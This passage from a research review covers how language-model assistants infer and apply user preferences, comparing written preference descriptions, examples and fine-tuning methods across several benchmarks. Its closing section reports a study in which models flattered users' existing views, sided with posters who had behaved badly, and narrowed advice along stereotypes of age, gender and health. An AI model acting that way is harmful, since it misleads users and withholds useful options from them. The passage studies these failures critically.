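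Validation can discard a true preference that applies only in some contexts. If the system checks "leave out the greeting" against two of the researcher's reviews and two letters to her mother, the scores might be 2, 2, -2 and -2. The mean would be 0, and the system would discard the component. "Leave out the greeting in reviews" would probably score 2, 2, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1, so the system would keep it. Naming the occasion in the component solves the problem here, but the model has to infer the right occasion first.

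Change over time is harder to handle, because a plain average gives old and new behaviour the same weight. Suppose the researcher numbers the points in four reviews and then stops. Each old review scores 2 for "number the points" and each new one scores -2. After three new reviews the mean is still 2/7 ≈ 0.29, so a system that uses PREDICT's threshold and checks all her reviews would keep the outdated preference. It would drop that preference after the fourth new review. The opposite preference, "don't number the points", would have a mean of only 2/9 ≈ 0.22 after the fifth and would pass after the sixth. From the fourth new review until the sixth, the system would have no instruction about numbering.

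How often a preference fades depends on what kind it is. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, examines 1,554 cases in which a person showed a sustained interest in a category of content. In 77% of them the person kept returning to the category, and in 13% the interest faded. Preferences for topics tend to vary more than writing habits do, so a preference for something like numbered lists may fade less often.

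Major events can change preferences more abruptly. For *HorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations in which users' preferences change, researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences related to a planned life event before it and again two weeks after. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Shifts this large are unlikely to be due only to people answering the questionnaire inconsistently. However, the study deliberately asked about preferences connected to the event, so the 17.5% figure doesn't apply to preferences in general.

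Assistants often fail to keep up with these changes. All 25 models tested on HorizonBench sometimes answered using a preference the user no longer had. In its conversations, users mention the event behind a change but don't state their new preferences, so the model has to infer them. In a PersonaMem-v3 test of expired short-term preferences, the memory system Mem0, combined with a search of stored facts, used the outdated preference 51.4% of the time. A search by topic can still find a stored fact that is no longer true, because the fact can remain relevant to the topic.

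ENOUGH is partly protected against outdated evidence because its training uses a person's earlier records to predict their later work. A record of an abandoned habit tends to make that later work less probable and so to receive a low value. After training, however, ENOUGH has to choose records without seeing what the user will write next. Liu and colleagues tested this weakness by adding a record on a relevant subject in which the user's action conflicted with the other evidence. The share of outputs that were worse than those produced with no history rose from 13.1% to 19.0%.

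A system could give recent texts more weight, so that it would detect sooner when the researcher stops numbering her points. But it would also be quicker to discard the preference after a single email she wrote in a hurry on her phone.

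## Is a written description better than the examples themselves?

A system could skip inferring and checking preferences by putting the researcher's five emails in the prompt and letting the model imitate them. In the experiments of Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, this in-context learning produced better writing than PROSE. Averaged over four language models and two tasks, the PPCM was 1.07 for PROSE's descriptions (about 73% as a scaled score), 1.37 for examples alone (about 84%) and 1.49 for the two together (about 88%). CIPHER's descriptions reached only 40%, so a poor description is much worse than the texts it came from.

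The averages hide a strong trend. The following table, calculated from the published scores, orders the models by their results on MMLU, a general knowledge test:

| Language model | Examples | PROSE description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.42 | 0.67 | 1.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.36 | 1.08 | 1.49 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.40 | 1.19 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.57 |

Examples worked about equally well with every model, while descriptions worked much better with the stronger ones. With GPT-4o, the two differed by only 0.03, well within the margin of error. If the trend continued, descriptions would beat examples with current models, but four old models are weak evidence, especially because GPT-4o also simulated the users. The paper's "up to 9%" improvement over examples from adding PROSE was also with GPT-4o. The average gain across all four models is about 4 points.

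### Format and tone

Examples did best when the user wanted a particular format, such as a summary in the style of a tweet, while descriptions did best when the preference was about tone, as with the user who wanted sharply critical paper reviews. This helps explain why examples led by 0.45 on summaries, where every user has a format preference, but only by 0.15 on emails.

A model can copy length, layout and hashtags from a few tweets, whereas a description has to name the format or list its features. Tone is harder to copy, probably because an example doesn't show which of its features come from the person. If the researcher's old emails are harsh, the model may attribute this to the drafts she was reviewing and return to its usual politeness for the next one. The instruction "be sharply critical" makes it clear that she wants harshness.

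Adding a description to the examples helped mainly with emails, where the PPCM rose from 1.39 with examples alone to 1.65. On summaries, it barely changed, from 1.35 to 1.34. The description slightly lowered the summary scores of three models and raised only GPT-4o's, from 1.24 to 1.46. An imperfect description of a format may distract a model from examples that already show the format.

Whether in-context learning leads also depends on the benchmark. On the summaries in PRELUDE, the older benchmark by Gao and colleagues, examples scored -0.71, hardly better than a system with no information about the user, which scored -0.74. PROSE scored 1.18. This large difference may be due more to how the system presented the examples than to what examples can convey, but it shows that putting a user's texts in a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will imitate them.

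### The comparison with human judges

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also asked 16 people, aged 19 to 58, to choose between pairs of texts. They preferred the combination of PROSE and examples to examples alone in 69.4% of cases, and to CIPHER in 91.8%. (The paper calls the winning method "PLUME+ICL", but PLUME is the benchmark, so this must mean PROSE with in-context learning.)

This is encouraging for the combination, but it doesn't show whether a written description is better than examples, because nobody compared PROSE alone with examples alone. The test was also narrow. Each comparison used 20 pairs of texts, from two sets of email preferences and two sets of summary preferences, with five runs of each. Even if all 16 people judged every pair, their 320 answers would concern only four synthetic users. The participants judged whether a text suited somebody else's invented preferences,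 which is easier than judging whether an assistant has captured their own. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues call for a full-scale trial with people.

### The practical case for each

The strongest argument for descriptions is still that the user can edit them. With a description, the researcher can get rid of the emojis by deleting a line. If the assistant has only examples, she would have to remove the emojis from all five emails or add an instruction that contradicts the examples.

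Descriptions are also much shorter than the examples. In PLUME, the examples took up about 6,500 characters, while GPT-4o's descriptions averaged about 490. This matters more for someone with years of history. Ju, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* that real users accumulate hundreds or thousands of records, which take a lot of computation to process with every request and may not fit in the prompt. A system can write a summary once and reuse it. Models also tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt.

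In principle, a description can also help with tasks for which the user has no examples. "Put the most serious problem first" makes sense for a presentation as well as an email. PLUME doesn't test this, because each of its users has only one kind of task.

The case for examples is that a summary has to leave things out before anyone knows what will matter. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) compares summaries of a user's whole conversation history with sentences retrieved for the current request. Two language models had to pick which of four responses best fitted the user. A summary of about 2,100 characters recovered 72% of the benefit of the full history with one model and 61% with the other. A summary of about 8,600 characters, or 5.5% of the history, recovered 100% and 87%.

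A long summary therefore lost little on average, but it could still fail badly on a particular request. For example, one user preferred modern skincare formulations to heritage remedies, but the summary was organised around the user's interest in art and left this preference out. Both models chose the wrong response with the summary and the correct one with the retrieved sentences. Liu and colleagues give this kind of failure as one reason for selecting a few records by matched replacement instead of keeping a permanent profile.

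Retrieval can select examples after a request arrives, while the writer of a summary has to predict what information will be useful for future requests. One response is to train the writer to make better predictions.

### Training the summary writer: POPI

PROSE relies on ordinary language models that have had no special training in describing people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, train a model for this purpose and judge each summary by whether it helps predict the user's choices. Their system has two parts:

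- The inference model reads what is known about a user, such as a few pairs of responses and which one she preferred, and writes a summary *z*.
- The generation model receives the summary with a new prompt *x* and writes a response.

All users share both models, so a new user needs a summary but no training. The objective adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training a model on choices between two responses. Let *y*₊ be the response the user preferred and *y*₋ the one she rejected. *P* is the probability that the generation model gives a response when it has the summary, and *P*₀ is the probability from a fixed reference model without it. Then

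margin = log [*P*(*y*₊ | *x*, *z*) / *P*₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − log [*P*(*y*₋ | *x*, *z*) / *P*₀(*y*₋ | *x*)]

loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × margin))]

where *β* is a constant. Suppose, with invented numbers and *β* = 0.1, that a summary raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 12 and lowers that of the rejected one by 8. The margin is 20 and the loss about 0.13. If the summary raises both by 12, the margin is 0 and the loss 0.69, the same as if it had no effect. "Prefers clear writing" therefore earns nothing when both responses are equally clear.

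Training has two stages. In the first, the generation model stays fixed while the inference model writes eight summaries for each user. Reinforcement learning then makes the inference model more likely to write summaries like those with the lowest loss in the group. A penalty keeps its style close to the original. The second stage is optional and trains the generation model to use the finished summaries.

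### What POPI achieved

Chen and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, for both parts. Three of their datasets have users defined by personas. ELIX asks for scientific explanations at one of five educational levels, Review concerns the sentiment and conciseness of media reviews, and Roleplay contains open-ended conversations with complex characters. GPT-4o, which knew the persona, judged whether each response suited the user better than one written without any information about her. A win rate of 50% therefore means no improvement. With the generation model fixed, the results were:

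| Information about the user | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her past choices, unprocessed | 49.3% | 53.5% | 35.3% |
| Summary before training | 47.4% | 57.7% | 39.4% |
| Summary after training | 63.8% | 81.0% | 55.4% |

The past choices took up more than 3,000 tokens, the untrained summaries about 530, and the trained summaries 53 on ELIX, 321 on Review and 200 on Roleplay. Here a trained summary clearly beats the examples behind it, the opposite of PROSE's average result. But these examples are much harder to use, because they are pairs of responses to other questions rather than texts the user wrote, and a small model has to read them all and work out what they have in common.

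When the generation model was also trained, the examples became more competitive with the summaries. On Review, past choices reached 89.5% and POPI's summaries 88.1%, which is within the margin of error. On AlignX, a large set of forum discussions, Chen and colleagues measured how often the information shifted the model's probabilities towards the response the user preferred. The original data scored 74.6% on the test that mixes all kinds of evidence, and the summaries 71.1%. They suggest that the inference model learns to discard details that the fixed generation model can't use but a trained one could.

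To see whether the summaries work with other generators, the researchers gave them to eight models that had played no part in the training, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini. The average win rates were:

| Information about the user | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her past choices, unprocessed | 63.1% | 62.9% | 43.0% |
| Summary before training | 55.8% | 54.3% | 47.6% |
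| Summary after training | 70.8% | 79.9% | 52.6% |

The summaries transferred well on two datasets. On ELIX, they did better than untrained summaries written by a 90-billion-parameter model, which averaged 64.0%. On Roleplay, the result depended heavily on the generator, ranging from 37.6% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 62.9% with DeepSeek-R1. Some of the larger models could also use raw examples well. On ELIX, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.4% with the past choices and 70.9% with POPI's summaries.

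### More specific, or only better prompts?

POPI's gains could come from summaries that say more about each user, or from wording that helps the generation model whoever the user is. The objective rewards both. Chen and colleagues show that the loss can be split as follows:

loss = error of the generation model + constant − information that the summary gives about the user's choice

A sentence that is the same for every user gives no information about any of them, so it can't improve the last term. It could still reduce the first term by helping the generation model predict what people choose.

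Several results suggest that the summaries became more specific with training. Before training, summaries on ELIX were long and had a similar structure for every user. Afterwards, the summary for a user with a child persona specified "child-centric language and simple definitions", while the summary for an expert specified technical accuracy and jargon. On Review, an untrained summary listed the qualities of any well-written review, while the trained one identified that the user liked positive reviews. Brevity alone doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers told the untrained model to write short summaries, which averaged 79 tokens, the win rate on ELIX stayed at 47.5%.

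But telling these users apart is easy. ELIX has five educational levels, so identifying a user's level takes at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, and the inference model may have learned little more than to choose among five short descriptions. The gain was smallest on Roleplay, where the personas are detailed, and the trained summary printed for that dataset contains only a few sentences about the user's general interests. The researcher's habits are closer to this harder case. A direct test would be to give each user somebody else's summary and measure how far the win rate falls, but none of the six ablations does this.

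Training summaries for usefulness can go wrong. In another experiment, with an even smaller model, Chen and colleagues alternated between training the two parts instead of finishing one first. The summaries grew from about 220 tokens to more than 2,000. Their win rate was 54.6% with the generation model trained alongside them but 17.0% with the original model, compared with 52.5% for summaries from the normal procedure. Alternating the training apparently produced text that only the generation model trained alongside it could use. Writing a summary in words is therefore not enough to make it work with other models.

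### Learning from other users instead of labelled tasks

Ju and colleagues note that earlier methods train a profile writer on tasks with known answers, such as which item a user clicked, and need new labels for each task. Their method, BUMP, replaces these labels with the user's own later behaviour and comparisons with other users. It hides one record from each user's history and has a language model write a profile from 15 others. A second, fixed model then does two ranking tests:

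1. Given the profile, it ranks the hidden record among eight records from other users.
2. Given the hidden record, it ranks the profile among eight profiles of other users.

In each test, the reward is

1 / log₂(rank + 1)

so first place earns 1, second place 0.63 and last place 0.30. The total reward is the sum of the two, minus a penalty if the profile is too long. Without the penalty, Ju and colleagues warn, the model would fill the profile with generic statements that make almost any record seem plausible.

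The second test, which has no equivalent in POPI's objective, directly penalises generic profiles. If all nine profiles were "prefers clear writing", the fixed model could only guess, and the average reward would be about 0.47. But removing this test lowered accuracy only from 80.9% to 79.9% on identifying an author's work and from 89.4% to 88.6% on a tagging task. Removing the first test lowered accuracy slightly more, to 79.0% and 88.3%.

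A profile can also be distinctive because of a person's subject rather than her preferences. In one of the paper's examples, a profile describes a researcher who works on personalised language models and recommendation. That detail alone would distinguish her from a chemist, though it doesn't describe how she likes to write. A version called BUMP+ makes the comparison harder by choosing other users with similar subjects, much as matched replacement does. It improved tagging accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.9%, and the authorship result fell to 80.1%.

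Trained profiles are still much better than untrained ones, as these results from LaMP show:

| Task and measure | No information | Untrained profile | BUMP+ | Raw history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, accuracy | 56.5% | 71.3% | 89.9% | 88.8% |
| Product ratings, mean error | 0.252 | 0.236 | 0.214 | 0.211 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.160 | 0.183 | 0.199 | 0.210 |

BUMP+ equalled or beat a writer trained with task labels on nine of 11 measures, so comparisons with other users can replace those labels. But the raw history, the user's 15 most recent records, beat BUMP+ on nine of 11 measures. According to the paper's text, BUMP+ beat the raw history on authorship and mean rating error, but the published scores show BUMP+ slightly behind on both.

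For headlines and other texts, Ju and colleagues attribute the raw history's lead to ROUGE, which counts shared words and so gives higher scores to the user's exact phrasing. But a writing assistant should reproduce some of that phrasing, so the result still counts in favour of examples. These figures also come from a model trained further for each task, and Ju and colleagues trained a separate profile writer for each task, so the main results don't show that one profile can serve them all.

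*Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) pursues that goal more directly. It trains a model to update an existing summary from new pairs of preferred and rejected items, so that a summary based on recommendations could later inform a conversation.

### A profile with instructions for using it

A description can be accurate but hard to apply. For example, "likes complex films" leaves unclear how a model should rate a simple film with a favourite actor. Otero and Parapar (2026), in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, address this with a profile that combines a narrative summary of the user's likes and dislikes with instructions for turning those tastes into ratings. The method uses ordinary prompts and doesn't train the model that writes the profile.

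In the printed example, the narrative describes a film viewer as having a "diverse range of movie preferences" and a liking for complex stories, which would fit a great many people. The instructions sort kinds of films into three levels of relevance and name examples of each, such as *Blade Runner* at the top and *Transformers* at the bottom. They are more specific than the narrative, partly because they put examples back into the description.

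Otero and Parapar tested the profiles on ratings by 500 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. A language model predicted ratings it hadn't seen, on a scale from 0 to 5. Its average error was 1.11 with the profile alone, 0.62 with the user's past ratings alone, and 0.91 with both, so adding the profile to the past ratings made individual predictions worse. Using both did slightly better than past ratings alone on the study's main task, using the predictions to rank recommendation systems. The resulting ranking by one common measure exactly matched the ranking based on real ratings, while past ratings alone gave a rank correlation of 0.99.

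The profile had one advantage over raw ratings. When the language model used profiles to fill in missing ratings, the resulting evaluation was less favourable to systems that recommend popular films. Otero and Parapar suggest that a list of famous titles signals their popularity to the model, while a description of tastes leaves the titles out. This benefit disappeared on a dataset containing only popular books. Because the model always received the narrative and the instructions together, the experiment can't show whether the instructions helped.

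### Training on the demonstrations themselves

A third option is to put the user's habits into the model's parameters. This usually requires a lot of text, but Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, do it with fewer than ten demonstrations. Their method, DITTO, works as follows:

1. It briefly fine-tunes a model on the user's texts.
2. The model writes several texts of its own for each of the same tasks.
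3. DITTO treats the user's text as better than anything the model wrote, and the model's later attempts as better than its earlier ones.
4. It trains the model on these comparisons with DPO, then returns to step 2.

A handful of demonstrations can produce many comparisons. About 70% of them compare the user's text with the model's latest attempts, 20% compare it with earlier attempts, and 10% compare the model's own attempts with one another. Like PROSE, DITTO learns from the difference between the model's text and the user's, but it does so without putting that difference into words.

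With Mistral 7B on texts by known authors, DITTO's win rate was 33.4 points higher than that of examples in the prompt. It was 18 points higher even when GPT-4, a much stronger model, received the examples. Shaikh and colleagues then had 16 people edit emails drafted by GPT-4 and used the finished versions as demonstrations. Here DITTO's win rate was 23.9 points higher than that of examples in the prompt, and 27.9 points higher than that of prompts the participants wrote themselves. So people's own descriptions of what they wanted were no better than examples, which supports inferring preferences from what people do. But these results date from 2024, and newer models may imitate examples well enough to reduce DITTO's lead.

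DITTO also needs access to the model's parameters and a separately trained version for each user. The researcher couldn't read what the model had learned about her, and she'd need to give new demonstrations to remove the emojis.

Later work has tried to avoid training a separate model for each person. In *MIRROR*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one model for all users and include each user's past texts in the prompt. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to copy a user's style at the expense of accuracy and completeness. In their method, the model first writes a draft. At each word of the draft, a copy of the model that can also see what the user actually wrote predicts the next word, and training moves the first model's predictions towards the copy's. Learning from its own drafts should make the model less likely to memorise the user's wording.

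Lai and colleagues report that their method had the best overall results on three writing tasks and lost less ability on three others than ordinary fine-tuning did. Their comparison also shows that training on one person's texts can make the output worse. When a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote scientific abstracts, a method that trains a separate add-on for each user scored 0.308 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.372 without any personalisation and 0.381 with relevant past texts in the prompt.

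## Do models fail at inferring preferences or at acting on them?

Suppose the model drafts the researcher's sixth email with a polite greeting. It may have failed to infer that she omits greetings, or it may have had the instruction "no greeting" in its prompt and written one anyway. The email looks the same in both cases, but the first failure calls for better inference and the second for more reliable instruction following.

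To find out which step failed, an experimenter can give a model the same task under three conditions:

1. The model acts directly from the demonstrations.
2. The model first states the preference it has inferred, then acts on that statement.
3. The model receives the true preference and acts on it.

In the third condition the model has nothing to infer, so any errors come from acting on the preference. Any additional errors in the second condition come from inference. The gap between the first and second conditions measures how much the model gains from stating the preference before it acts.

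The PROSE experiments partly separate the two kinds of failure. With the true preferences, the assistant scored only 0.17 below the maximum PPCM of 2, and this loss comes from acting on preferences. With PROSE's descriptions, it scored another 0.76 lower, and this loss comes from inferring them. But instructions about style are fairly easy to follow, so the experiments gave the assistant little chance to fail at acting on preferences.

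### The Preference-based Planning benchmark

Planning a series of household tasks is a harder test of acting. Xu, Yang and colleagues, in *Inferring the Unspoken*, ran all three conditions on a benchmark called Preference-based Planning (PBP), set in a simulated home. It contains 290 preferences at three levels:

- 75 concern the details of a single action, such as filling a glass halfway or to the top.
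- 135 are rules for placing and handling things, such as keeping fruit in the fridge or on the table.
- 80 concern the order of tasks, such as preparing food before doing anything else.

The main results cover only the rules and the ordering preferences.

In each of 5,000 test cases, the system gets three unlabelled demonstrations, followed by a new scene and an instruction that leaves the choice open. PBP tests whether the system can make that choice without asking the user. In one case, the user puts apples, oranges, a banana and a strawberry on the bed, a DVD and a pen on tables, and a textbook on a bookshelf. The new scene contains a grape, a pencil and a banana, and the preference to infer is "put fruit on the bed". GPT-4.1 moved the grape and the banana to the bed and left the pencil alone. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, put all three on the bed, although the user had never put stationery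 there.

The error measure is the edit distance between the system's plan and the correct one. It works like Gao and colleagues' measure of editing effort, but counts changes to actions instead of tokens. If the correct plan is to wash an apple, cut it and put it on the table, a system that only cuts it and puts it on the counter has an error of 2, one for the missing wash and one for the wrong place. The correct plans average about 16 actions for rules and 36 for ordering.

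GPT-5.5 received the demonstrations as text, with a description of each scene and a log of the actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro received frames from a video filmed from the user's viewpoint. Their average errors were:

| Condition | Rules, GPT-5.5 | Rules, Gemini | Ordering, GPT-5.5 | Ordering, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts directly from demonstrations | 6.07 | 8.72 | 21.92 | 24.51 |
| States the preference first | 2.41 | 4.28 | 12.48 | 12.57 |
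| Receives the true preference | 0.14 | 0.16 | 9.77 | 10.24 |

In a separate check, every language model carried out the literal instruction more than 95% of the time, so misunderstood instructions can't explain much of the failures.

### Is inference the bottleneck?

Xu and colleagues conclude that the failure is "largely one of acquisition rather than planning", where acquisition means inferring the preference. Their results for rules support this conclusion. GPT-5.5 made almost no mistakes when given the true rule, so inference accounts for 94% of the errors that remained after it stated the rule itself (2.27 of 2.41).

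With ordering preferences, by contrast, most of the errors that remain after these models state the preference come from planning. For GPT-5.5, 12.48 errors remained after it stated the preference, and 9.77 of those (78%) persisted when it received the true one. For Gemini, the share was 81%. The researchers acknowledge that the planning error persists and attribute it to the difficulty of long plans, but their overall conclusion doesn't reflect its size.

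Some of the ordering error may not come from real mistakes. The measure compares each plan with a single reference sequence, but there are many acceptable ways to prepare a steak and then wash a bowl. A plan that keeps the user's order but differs in its details would still count as partly wrong.

Two weaker models had trouble acting even on simple rules, so better inference would have helped them very little. Llama 3 8B had an error of 9.67 with the rule it inferred and 8.22 with the true one. For EILEV, a small model designed to learn from videos, the errors were 12.89 and 11.18.

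The gain from stating the preference first is also hard to interpret, because the conditions differ in more than one way. The prompt in the first condition doesn't mention preferences, while the prompt in the second lists every possible preference and asks the model to choose one. This makes inference much easier than in ordinary use, since nobody can give an assistant a complete list of the habits a researcher might have.

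In an additional experiment that helps separate these effects, the researchers told Gemini to work out the preference silently and output only the plan. On rules, this reduced the error from 8.72 to 4.56, and stating the preference reduced it only slightly more, to 4.28. On ordering, the error fell from 24.51 to 15.73 with the silent version and to 12.10 with a stated preference (the main results give 12.57). Most of the improvement therefore came from prompting the model to consider preferences, although writing them down made a clear difference for the longer plans. The paper doesn't give the prompt for the silent version, so it is unclear whether it also included the list.

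### What the demonstrations contribute

The researchers also measured how often each model named the right preference, with and without the three demonstrations:

| Model and input | Rules, with | Rules, without | Ordering, with | Ordering, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, text | 92.5% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 18.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | 63.3% | 31.9% | 52.1% | 14.3% |

GPT-5.5 chose the right rule from the list in 82% of cases without having seen the user do anything. The instruction, the scene and common sense were usually enough, and demonstrations added only about 10 points. On the ordering tasks, demonstrations added 59 points. The ordering tasks are therefore a much better test of learning about a particular person, but they also provide weaker evidence that inference is the bottleneck.

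Wrong rules alone probably don't explain GPT-5.5's average error of 2.41, because it named the wrong rule in only 7.5% of cases. If its plans were as good as with the true rule whenever it named the right one, each wrong rule would have to cause about 30 errors, in plans that should have about 16 actions. More likely, some answers counted as correct but were less precise than the true rule. The scoring accepted answers with a similar meaning, so "tools on the shelf" might have passed for "tools on the upper shelf". If so, part of the extra error from inferring preferences comes from answers that, like "prefers direct, concise writing", are roughly right but too vague to act on.

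The researchers varied the number of demonstrations from one to five to see whether more evidence helps. Both naming and planning generally improved with more demonstrations, but each extra one helped less than the one before. EILEV sometimes did worse with five than with three, and the researchers attribute this to noise from the extra video frames.

They also tested whether a preference carries over to an unfamiliar scene. In the main experiments, the demonstrations and the new task share only the preference. In an easier version, they also share the room and its objects. GPT-5.5's accuracy on ordering fell from 86.9% in the easier version to 78.0% in the main experiments, and Gemini's fell from 68.2% to 52.1%. Both models lost less than three percentage points on rules.

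Xu and colleagues argue that models working from video tie a preference partly to the room where they saw it, while a preference stated in words transfers to other rooms. The first claim fits Gemini's larger loss, but EILEV lost only 4.8 points on ordering, fewer than GPT-5.5, though from a much lower starting point. This experiment can't support the second claim, because all the models had to state the preference in words. Testing it would require comparing plans made directly from demonstrations with plans made from stated preferences, in both familiar and unfamiliar rooms. It is also unclear how much of Gemini's disadvantage comes from the video, since no model received the demonstrations in both forms.

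### Preferences in long conversations

PBP supplies the relevant demonstrations, but an assistant that has talked with someone for months first has to find the evidence. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) study this problem with RealPref, a benchmark with 100 synthetic users and 1,300 preferences. Each user has ten preferences that come up in conversation and three more that a reader could infer from those ten.

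GPT-4.1 wrote four versions of how a user reveals each of the ten. One user, for example, finds gym workouts monotonous and would rather dance at community events. In the different versions, she does the following:

- She states this outright in a single message.
- She mentions it during a longer conversation about her weekends.
- She implies it, by remarking that she has never understood how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every day.
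- She reveals it over several conversations. At first she plans to try the gym, and later she reports that dancing in a flash mob was much more fun.

The researchers add unrelated conversations until the history has between 2,000 and 247,000 tokens. They then ask a question that doesn't mention the preference, such as how to stay active in one's free time. An LLM judge rates the answer from 1 to 5 on awareness of the preference, how well the content fits it, and general quality.

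A preliminary test shows that these preferences are easy to infer once someone has found the right conversation. Given only the relevant passage, human testers chose the correct answer out of four in 98% of cases when the user had implied the preference, and in 96% when she had revealed it over several conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, did about as well. These scores are slightly inflated because the correct option often stands out from the other three, and the model chose it 56% of the time without reading any conversation. But on true-or-false questions, the model scored 55% without the conversation, close to chance, and 95% to 97% with it.

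The full histories were much harder. Scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini fell significantly with each increase in length. They also fell when the length stayed at 142,000 tokens but more of the unrelated conversation came at the end, putting the preference further from the question. Both models did worse with implied preferences than with stated ones. Most of the other models showed weaker trends or none. Guo and colleagues suggest that these models hardly used the preferences in the first place, so making the preferences harder to find changed little.

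The simplest remedy was a one-sentence reminder to recall the user's preferences and answer accordingly. At 142,000 tokens, this improved the GPT-5 models' answers about as much as giving them worked examples or retrieving the five most relevant exchanges. The reminder contains no information about the user, so these models must have been able to find and apply many preferences that they had not been using. At 247,000 tokens, retrieval helped most, which suggests that finding the evidence had become the main difficulty.

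Retrieval also has a weakness, because it looks for text that resembles the question. A small additional experiment compared it with Mem0, which extracts and stores information about the user in advance. Their awareness scores were nearly the same when users had stated their preferences (4.45 for retrieval and 4.48 for Mem0), but when users had revealed them over several conversations, retrieval scored 3.70 and Mem0 4.29. Writing a preference down in advance seems to help here, as it did in PBP. However, part of the difference may come from GPT-5 mini, which processed Mem0's memories but did not write the answers.

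### From several preferences to a general one

RealPref's remaining 300 preferences never appear in the conversations. One user likes street food and dislikes fine dining, prefers quirky guesthouses to hotel chains, and enjoys experimenting with unconventional makeup. GPT-4.1 inferred from these tastes that she values novelty and would therefore prefer independent films to formulaic blockbusters. RealPref tests whether a model given only the original tastes suggests films that suit her.

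All the models did worse on these general preferences than on the original ones. With the reminder, most scored higher on the general preferences than they had on the original ones without it, so much of their difficulty was that they didn't try to use what they knew. The GPT-5 models also improved, but not to that level, and working out the general preference seems to have been an additional obstacle for them.

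An assistant probably should not make all these inferences. The researchers require them to stay within closely related areas, such as work emails and project reports. Inferring someone's taste in films from their choices of food, hotels and makeup stretches that rule considerably, and plenty of people like both street food and blockbusters. The benchmark counts the inference as correct because a language model generated it and the researchers found it reasonable, but only a real user's choice of films could confirm it.

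RealPref's scoring also rewards models for making their personalisation obvious. An answer gets a high score for awareness only if it mentions the preference, and the top score requires an answer "deeply focused" on it. This helps the judge detect whether the model remembered the preference, but an assistant that did this on every question would soon become tiresome.

### Applying a preference where it doesn't belong

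An assistant can infer a preference correctly, remember it, and then apply it to a task where it is irrelevant or harmful. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* with PRISK, a set of 3,000 test cases. They gave 13 models a profile with ten attributes, including age, occupation, health, emotional state and a stated preference. Unlike the invented attributes in MirageBench, these attributes are true of the simulated user, so any harm comes from how the model uses them.

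Each model answered under four conditions: with no information about the user, with the profile, with memories retrieved from past conversations, and with both. The researchers looked for three problems.

Irrelevant personalisation means bringing in details about the user that the answer doesn't need. For example, a retired police officer asked how GDP differs from GNP. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained the difference correctly but added that GDP measures an economy's health much as crime statistics measure a city's safety.

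Narrowing means leaving out useful options. The researchers collected models' answers to 100 requests for advice on behalf of 50 personas, and an LLM marked which options would be useful to each persona. They then measured what share of these options a personalised answer contained.

Sycophancy means shifting an assessment towards what the user already thinks. When a user who disliked German idealism asked for an evaluation of the philosopher Hegel, GPT-5.4 told him that "Hegel often seems to turn insight into fog."

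The table shows the average scores across the 13 models. Higher scores are better on all three measures.

| Measure, from 0 to 100 | No information | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids irrelevant personal details | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Includes useful options | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Resists sycophancy | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

The paper's headline figures of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7% are the differences in points between the first and last columns. For irrelevant details, the starting score is close to 100 almost by definition, because a model that knows nothing about the user can't mention her job. The average also combines very different scores from individual models. With the profile alone, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.7.

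The profile did far more damage than the memories, but the system included the profile in every prompt and added memories only when a separate check found that the question called for them. That check probably kept many irrelevant memories out of the prompts for factual questions.

The evidence about sycophancy is the strongest because the researchers changed the preference themselves. When they reversed it in the profile, 94.8% of the responses switched sides. Another test used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, limited to cases where the community had decided they had. Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with the poster 67.5% of the time without a profile, and adding the profile raised this by 19.5 percentage points.

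Narrowing the options is harder to judge, because a shorter list can help the user. It is more troubling when the omissions follow stereotypes. On a question about earning extra income, models steered personas aged 22 or younger towards online surveys and small digital tasks, steered women towards selling crafts, and seldom suggested consulting to people in poor health. These patterns come from a single question with 42 possible answers, compared across several attributes, so some of the statistically significant differences may be due to chance.

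People who rated the answers often didn't mind the changes. In the test of irrelevant details, answers written without any information about the user averaged 3.1 for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and answers written with both the profile and the memories averaged 3.6. In the test of narrowing, the usefulness rating fell only from 4.6 to 4.3, although the share of useful options had halved. But readers can't easily notice when the assistant has left out an option, and the raters were not the people described in the profiles.

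PRISK doesn't test preference descriptions like PROSE's, which mostly concern style. "Number the points" is unlikely to distort an assessment of Hegel. But "be sharply critical", inferred from the researcher's reviews, could harm a student if the assistant applied it to their reference. PROSE's assistant is told to emphasise every preference heavily, which would make this mistake more likely.

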